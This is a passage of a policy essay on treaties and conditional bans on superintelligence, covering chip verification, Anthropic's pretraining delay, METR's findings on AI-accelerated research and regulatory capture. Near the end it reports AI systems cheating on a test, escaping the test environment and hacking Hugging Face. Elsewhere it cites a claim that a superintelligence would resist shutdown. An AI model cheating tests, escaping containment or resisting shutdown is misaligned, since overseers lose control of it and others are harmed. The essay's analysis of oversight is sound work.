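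Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a similar figure for the American lead, rarely more than six to twelve months, but draws a different conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants to slow down instead. The earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to work on alignment.

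Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's reply in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. It recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, the group would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

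The disagreement is mostly about how long safety research needs. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two would help a great deal, a leading country could get some of that time by using up its lead. If MIRI is right that the research could take decades, a halt by one country would achieve little except as a first step toward getting others to halt. The AI Futures Project's plan uses a halt this way, and the game gives the idea some support, because a pause that hurt the country making it would make the other government more confident that its rival meant to halt. But China would also have to think the danger high enough to justify restraint.

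### Checking the chips

Nobody can see an algorithm from outside a building, so Scher and colleagues would check mainly for chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones, and few companies can make them. Verification would go roughly as follows:

1. Governments find the chips that already exist, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.
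2. They track each new chip from the factory, so that nobody can smuggle it out of the system.
3. Owners move any large group of chips to a monitored site. The limit elsewhere is the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. Inspectors at the monitored sites check whether the chips are running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones.

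Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the monitoring, but engineers still have to develop them. Scher and colleagues reject a scheme in which owners volunteer their chips, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some.

Research is harder to observe than chips, but the drafters argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance general AI. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check which algorithms were used in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty permits with approval. An algorithm that was not on the approved list would probably mean that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

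Inspections only detect cheating. Members would respond to a government that openly broke the treaty, or never joined, with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions at first, and could escalate to "other means" of disrupting its AI work. The drafters expect most countries to join once the United States and China have, because members would get security guarantees and access to AI for permitted uses. That seems plausible for countries that depend on one of the two, but it is less clear what would persuade a nuclear power that depends on neither.

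This kind of inspection has some precedent. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the 1987 treaty on these weapons, with inspectors present. But the treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of cheating, and ideas for better algorithms are much harder to count than missiles.

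### What would defeat the inspectors?

Better algorithms are the main threat. If they keep cutting the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, inspectors will have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips to keep the same control over what people can build. The 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five after one year and two after the next. After three years, a single chip would be over the limit. Ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to build the systems the limit is meant to prevent, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those computers.

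They would restrict research to prevent this, but progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once. Inspectors could adjust to a steady trend, but they might get no warning of another jump like the transformer, or of a way to build AI that needs few chips.

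Hardware is the other weakness. The longer governments wait, the more chips they have to find and the more likely it is that some state has built a secret site. Even with perfect records, a country could seize the monitored chips on its own territory and start a large training run. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. The drafters keep the chips and factories so that people can go on using existing AI, and accept that other countries would have less time to react.

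The treaty is also designed for models that cannot yet do AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues write that once a model can automate much of that work, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, and the controls would be more invasive. In late 2025, they thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. By September 2026, Amodei was reporting that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation. If he is right, a treaty signed in 2027 would probably need some of the more invasive controls from the start.

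### Surveillance and concentrated power

Critics object to the enforcement measures even if they work. Interviewing researchers about their work, and punishing some of them for publishing it, is more intrusive than inspecting data centres, which ordinary people never go near. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor already fear that limits on AI would permanently expand what governments can forbid, and this treaty would give two governments the leading say over what everyone else may compute.

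Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse several parts of the agreement, including the centralised chips, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They suggest narrow legal powers, control by several countries and openness about how officials use the powers. They also point out that the United States already carries out extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

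Their main defence is that the alternative is worse. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it, and they could make their power permanent. This is an odd argument for MIRI to make, because MIRI thinks a superintelligence built soon would obey nobody and would kill everyone, including those people. But the argument works well against critics who expect control to be easy, because they have more reason to worry about who would have it.

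The surveillance objection would get stronger the longer a halt lasted. Monitoring a few hundred large sites for five years is a modest intrusion by the standards of nuclear arms control. But unless the limits on research hold, better algorithms will reduce the computing power needed to build a dangerous system, which pushes monitoring toward home computers. Monitoring those for decades would be a police state. So people who dislike surveillance have a reason to want a short halt, while people who think alignment is very hard expect a long one.

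### Anthropic slows down

Anthropic tested the race objection on a small scale when it delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

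The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is small because Anthropic's research would continue during the delay.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that this too would cause a limited delay, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

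| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
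| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Nobody has been able to check such a model against a real case of AI automating its own development. Still, the waiting periods would have to add several times as much time as estimated to provide Amodei's extra year or two.

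The delay is evidence against the crudest form of the objection, that competition makes any voluntary restraint impossible. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a bigger sacrifice than the delay alone. But Anthropic could give up that much time and stay in the race, whereas it would lose the race if it halted until somebody proved superintelligence controllable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September, after earlier temporary slowdowns, that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than companies deciding case by case.

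### Washington, Beijing and London

A treaty would depend as much on what the Chinese government believes as on what American companies do. In September 2026, the government sounded unconvinced by a week of warnings from Silicon Valley. It rebuffed what it saw as "fearmongering", according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times column whose author thinks Beijing worries more about people using AI to tear society apart. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, adds that Beijing sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. But *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Straits Times news report, described policymakers preparing for some of the same risks that worried Anthropic's researchers.

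Amodei's plan combines talks with China and continued limits on its access to chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the combination, arguing that America's advantage lets it take reasonable precautions and that it has other ways to restrain China. Chip controls make an American slowdown less risky for America, but they also create a problem for the plan by giving China a reason to think the slowdown is a trick.

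On 16 November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that an "intelligence explosion" might leave AI with aims that conflict with what people want, and could even endanger humanity's survival. According to Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The essay does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Meanwhile, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". An official Chinese journal has now described the outcome that makes restraint worthwhile in the game, but outsiders don't know how likely China's leaders think it is.

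The United States and China have at least started talking. In September they agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In its account of the talks, China proposed that the two sides jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

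Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work.

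None of these agreements limits what anyone may train. A channel for reporting incidents could still help, because a government that hears about the other side's accidents may come to share that side's estimate of the danger. But the channel would do little to reassure either government that the other had stopped.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). The G20 is a sensible place to begin because it includes the United States, China and several countries that might take the lead if those two stopped. But the compact as proposed would not halt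 anything, and governments could not rely on its independent checks to show that a rival had halted unless those checks covered chips and training runs.

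## Is the rule too weak?

Some people who want superintelligence stopped think a conditional prohibition is too weak, because it implies that the danger is a problem evidence might one day solve.

### Should the ban be permanent?

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Roman Yampolskiy uses "AI safety skeptic" for someone who accepts that AI is dangerous but doubts that it can be made safe, in theory or at least in practice. A safety skeptic would find the *Statement on Superintelligence* misleading, because its condition for lifting the ban may lead readers to assume that safe superintelligence is coming. The condition also gives companies a reason to keep their staff, chips and investors ready for the end of the ban, and the more they spend on preparing, the harder they will press for a condition they can meet. A permanent ban would give them a reason to invest in something else.

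The present danger does not easily justify a permanent ban, though. Alex Sobel, who introduced the British bill, argues in The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that nobody would control a superintelligence built with anything resembling today's methods, and that it would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. If he is right, the ban should last until developers have better methods. He also quotes Geoffrey Irving's view that the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI "yet". Like the Statement's condition, this leaves open that people might safely build it later.

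The usual reply to safety skeptics is that nobody has proved control to be impossible, and that if it is, a conditional ban would never end because developers could never produce the evidence needed to lift it. A conditional ban and a permanent one give different results in only two situations. If control is possible and somebody demonstrates it, a permanent ban loses the benefits of superintelligence. A conditional ban ends in catastrophe if control is impossible but a developer convinces the regulator otherwise.

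Let *q* be the chance that control is impossible and *e* the chance that a regulator would wrongly approve a system in that case. Let *C* be the harm of a catastrophe and *G* the benefit of a superintelligence that works. If researchers would eventually demonstrate control wherever it was possible, a permanent ban is better when

*q* × *e* × *C* > (1 − *q*) × *G*

If there is an even chance that control is impossible, and a 5 per cent chance that regulators would wrongly approve a system in that case, a permanent ban is better than a conditional one only if the catastrophe would be more than 20 times as bad as success would be good. For someone who is 90 per cent sure that control is impossible, the threshold falls to about 2.2 times. But if regulators never made this mistake, the conditional ban would be at least as good, however small the chance of control. So even someone convinced that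 control is impossible has to argue that people might believe in a method of control that doesn't work in order to justify a permanent ban.

A permanent ban could also discourage research on control, which people would need if some country broke the ban. Yampolskiy lists "AI Can't be Safe" among the arguments people give against worrying about AI risk. He quotes Stuart Russell on people who accept that the problems are real but consider them unsolvable and so see no point in working on them.

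### Does the rule start too late?

A company that used its AI to build better AI could go from a permitted system to a forbidden one without releasing anything. If this recursive self-improvement were fast enough, a regulator waiting for a superintelligence would learn of it only after it had been built.

The most detailed evidence on how close companies are to this comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. The team reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

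*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani (2026), reports that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

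The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Progress may also have sped up less on messier work than on well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade automatically. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

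Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling would mean more than it seems to. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If both matter equally and the computing power for experiments hasn't sped up, researchers' output has to rise ninefold (three squared).

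Cotra's range for this is four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas first, so she puts the present figure at perhaps ten, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. If the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation could easily fail, for example if computing power for experiments runs short. But a government that starts drafting rules only when the acceleration becomes obvious might not have time to finish.

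Google DeepMind gave a calmer account of its own work. In October 2026, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the research were being automated, but people remained involved. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

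Both statements could be true. The newspaper describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists design, train, debug and enhance its successors, which would include an ordinary coding assistant. Experts have disagreed about this for some time. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by a Georgetown University research centre, contrasts observers who expect fully automated research and a loss of human control with others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools. A law that banned "recursive self-improvement" without defining it might be read as forbidding nearly everything Google does or none of it.

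#### Choosing a trigger

Campaigners target precursors because they want the rule to take effect while people can still enforce it. Each possible trigger has its own problem.

| What triggers the rule | Had developers reached it by late 2026? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Depends on the danger | Misses what companies do with unreleased models |
| Superintelligence | No | A regulator may recognise it too late |
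| AI doubles the pace of progress | Probably at Anthropic, but not at Google by its October account | The speed-up is hard to measure |
| AI does research without human approval at each stage | Outsiders can't tell | Also catches automated safety research |

The study of Anthropic shows how much a regulator would miss by looking only at released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone are consistent with Anthropic making one big jump and then progressing at its usual rate. That explanation becomes untenable only when the unreleased models are included.

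Anthropic's safety policy already sets its own trigger, a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when progress is at least twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

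The measured speed-up was between 1.1 and 2.9 times, so whether Anthropic would have to stop depends on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator had to show that progress had doubled, Anthropic could dispute the measurement and continue, but if Anthropic had to show that it hadn't, the company would probably fail and have to stop. Measuring also takes time. At double speed, about five months of progress at the old rate would happen during the 11 weeks of the study.

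*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how far AI has automated AI research, whether safety work is speeding up as much as capabilities, and whether people's ability to oversee the research is keeping pace. A trigger based on oversight would be closer to the danger, because fast progress that people can check is much less worrying than slower progress that they can't. Dario Amodei fears that self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems, and wrote in September that it "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". But oversight is probably even harder to measure than speed.

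An early trigger will stop some work that isn't dangerous yet, which anyone who wants a margin of safety should expect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, yet found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The drawback is that the rule, like the American bill, would also restrict general AI of the kind people already use.

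The objection is therefore sound against a rule that takes effect only once a superintelligence exists, but it does not undermine the presumption of danger. The Statement calls for a prohibition on "development", which a legislature could define to include automated AI research.

### Control by whom?

The Statement requires that a superintelligence be controllable but doesn't specify who would control it. Sobel writes that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be a threat in its own right, rather than a weapon that a country could wield. But a system that met the Statement's condition would be such a weapon, and the stronger the evidence of control, the more a country could rely on it.

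Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and workers can go on strike. A superintelligence that replaced both and always followed orders would remove that check, and its owners could use it to watch for anyone planning to replace them. Scher and colleagues think that between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. A safety case that proved the system could never escape would not protect everyone else from those people.

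In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route in which nobody has to seize power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, buy things and take part. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from companies run by AI, that reason would be weaker, much as some governments funded by oil can ignore their citizens.

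People could lose influence through steps that each look sensible to the person taking them. A company replaces staff with cheaper AI because its competitors have, and an official relies on AI advice because it is usually better. People who lose their wages then have less money to influence politics, and a government that needs them less may be slower to protect their incomes. All this could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. Each system could also have an excellent safety case, because a safety case examines one system in one setting and this harm comes from millions of systems together.

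A permanent ban on superintelligence might not prevent this either, since general systems well below that level could replace most workers. The ban would probably slow the process by leaving some jobs that only people could do.

One answer is that people could use obedient AI to defend themselves. A voter with a loyal and very capable adviser might understand a budget better than any voter does now. This would help if nearly everyone had such an adviser and if understanding were what people lacked, but much less if they understood what was happening and had lost the power to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues are also forecasting. No country has yet run its economy mostly on AI labour, so nobody knows whether voters would keep their influence after employers stopped needing their work.

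Defenders of the rule can fairly say that one law doesn't have to solve every problem. The FDA doesn't ask whether a drug will make its manufacturer too powerful, because competition law deals with that. But competition law corrects abuses after they occur, and a government might be unable to restrain a company that owned a superintelligence. The argument for acting before a loss of control therefore also applies to an irreversible seizure of power.

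A stricter condition could deal with part of the problem by requiring developers to show who could give the system orders, which orders it would refuse, and how the public could remove the people who give them. Important orders might require the agreement of several institutions that don't answer to one another. The demand for "strong public buy-in" also gives voters some leverage, because they could withhold their consent until satisfied about who would be in charge and who would benefit. But they would have that leverage only until the ban ended, whereas the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could take decades.

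### A wrong or captured verdict

Even a careful regulator may approve a system that nobody can control, and the risk that an approved system is uncontrollable can be much higher than the regulator's error rate. Suppose that one in ten of the systems developers submit is controllable, and that the regulator approves 95 per cent of the controllable systems and 5 per cent of the others. About a third of the systems it approves are then uncontrollable, because most of the systems submitted were. If companies press the regulator into accepting weaker evidence, so that it approves 20 per cent of the uncontrollable systems, the share rises to about two thirds.

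This kind of pressure can exist without bribery or lies. Yampolskiy points out that AI developers' careers, reputations and stock options all depend on being allowed to continue, so they find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. Whoever picks the experts also has a lot of influence over the verdict. Yampolskiy argues that most AI researchers aren't experts on safety, just as someone who knows everything about cement may not know where to put the emergency exits.

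METR's reviews of Anthropic give some idea of what a company's case looks like when outsiders can check it. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's evidence included a survey on how people used its models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR agreed with the main conclusion of the August report, but according to Chan and Huamani, it found that the public version understated how fast progress was accelerating.

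The public can't check METR's reasoning in turn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason, since publishing the details might speed up the race, but any company could use it to justify hiding almost anything about how it builds its best models.

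These examples mostly support outside review, which found mistakes in Anthropic's reasoning within months. But Anthropic had invited the reviewers, and nothing depended on their verdict. It might have given METR less access if METR had been able to shut down the company's research.

Opponents of superintelligence could also capture the standard. Yampolskiy notes that governments and activists may also spread misinformation for their own ends. A panel appointed by people who never want superintelligence could ask for another test each time a developer came close to passing.

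A permanent ban has this problem too, because companies could lobby a legislature to repeal it or to narrow the definition of superintelligence until it excluded their own product. But they would have to do so in public and win a vote, whereas a regulator can lower a standard in a technical document that few people read. This is probably the best practical argument for a permanent ban. A conditional ban could have the same protection if a legislature had to confirm the scientific finding. That would make a wrongful approval less likely, but it would also make Nick Bostrom's "permaban" more likely, because the legislature could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

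### The doomed climber

The objections so far assume that making AI safer is at least worth attempting. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne question that assumption in *AI Safety*. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, but with chalk she will climb higher first, and the fall may kill her. They conclude it would be irresponsible to give her the chalk.

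Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will fail at some point, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached by its first failure.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

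It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is very implausible, and they ask readers which premise they would give up. They don't extend the argument to safety in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

Most readers will want to reject the first premise, because good enough safety measures might prevent the failure altogether. To see how good they would have to be, suppose that without safety work, AI fails early and kills 10,000 people. With safety work, AI becomes far more powerful and fails with probability *p*, but a failure kills all eight billion people. Safety work then saves lives on average only if *p* is below 10,000 divided by eight billion, or one in 800,000.

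Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone could make AI that reliable, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. They also compare making AI almost perfectly safe to hitting an ever smaller bullseye, which gets disproportionately harder, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage without aiming at anything. Having AI do the safety work doesn't reassure them, because the same abilities can cause harm, and even a brief lead for the harmful uses could be disastrous.

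The argument fails in at least three situations. One is when the early fall is already fatal. Cappelen and colleagues admit that if the damage has a maximum, their reasoning applies only below the height at which a fall might kill. If the first failure without safety work would also kill eight billion people, any reduction in its probability is worth having. MIRI's researchers fear that humanity would not survive the first serious failure, so this argument for leaving AI unsafe should not persuade them.

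It also fails if the climb continues after an accident. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, but an AI company that has an accident keeps its chips, code and staff, and can carry on from where it was. An early accident then prevents a later, worse one only if people learn from it or stop because of it. Cappelen and colleagues answer the appeal to learning by saying that their reasoning applies to each climb in turn, which seems to miss this difference between the climber and the company. They also discuss the view that only a serious accident would make people stop for good, which they call somewhat naive, but they admit that they have no decisive argument against it.

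Measures that make a fall less harmful are the other exception. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them on the way down, and Cappelen and colleagues accept that they might be a great idea. Keeping an AI system away from power grids and weapons laboratories might work the same way.

The one small accident so far came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's systems looked for ways to cheat on a test, escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the information they needed. Sobel called it an early warning shot and used it to argue for his bill, and American lawmakers began considering powers to shut down dangerous AI. But companies went on building more powerful models. Because the incident killed nobody, it is a poor guide to how governments would react to 10,000 deaths. Still, it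 gives little support to the hope that small accidents will stop this development without a law.

Unlike a safety measure that only delays failure until AI is more powerful, a ban on superintelligence limits how powerful AI becomes. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as policies that might follow from their argument. But a ban that ends when a system is shown to be safe rewards developers for making systems safe enough to pass the test. A system could pass and still fail later, after people had given it much more power. Someone who accepts the four premises should therefore want either a very strict standard of proof or a ban that no evidence can lift, and should regard a weak standard as worse than either.
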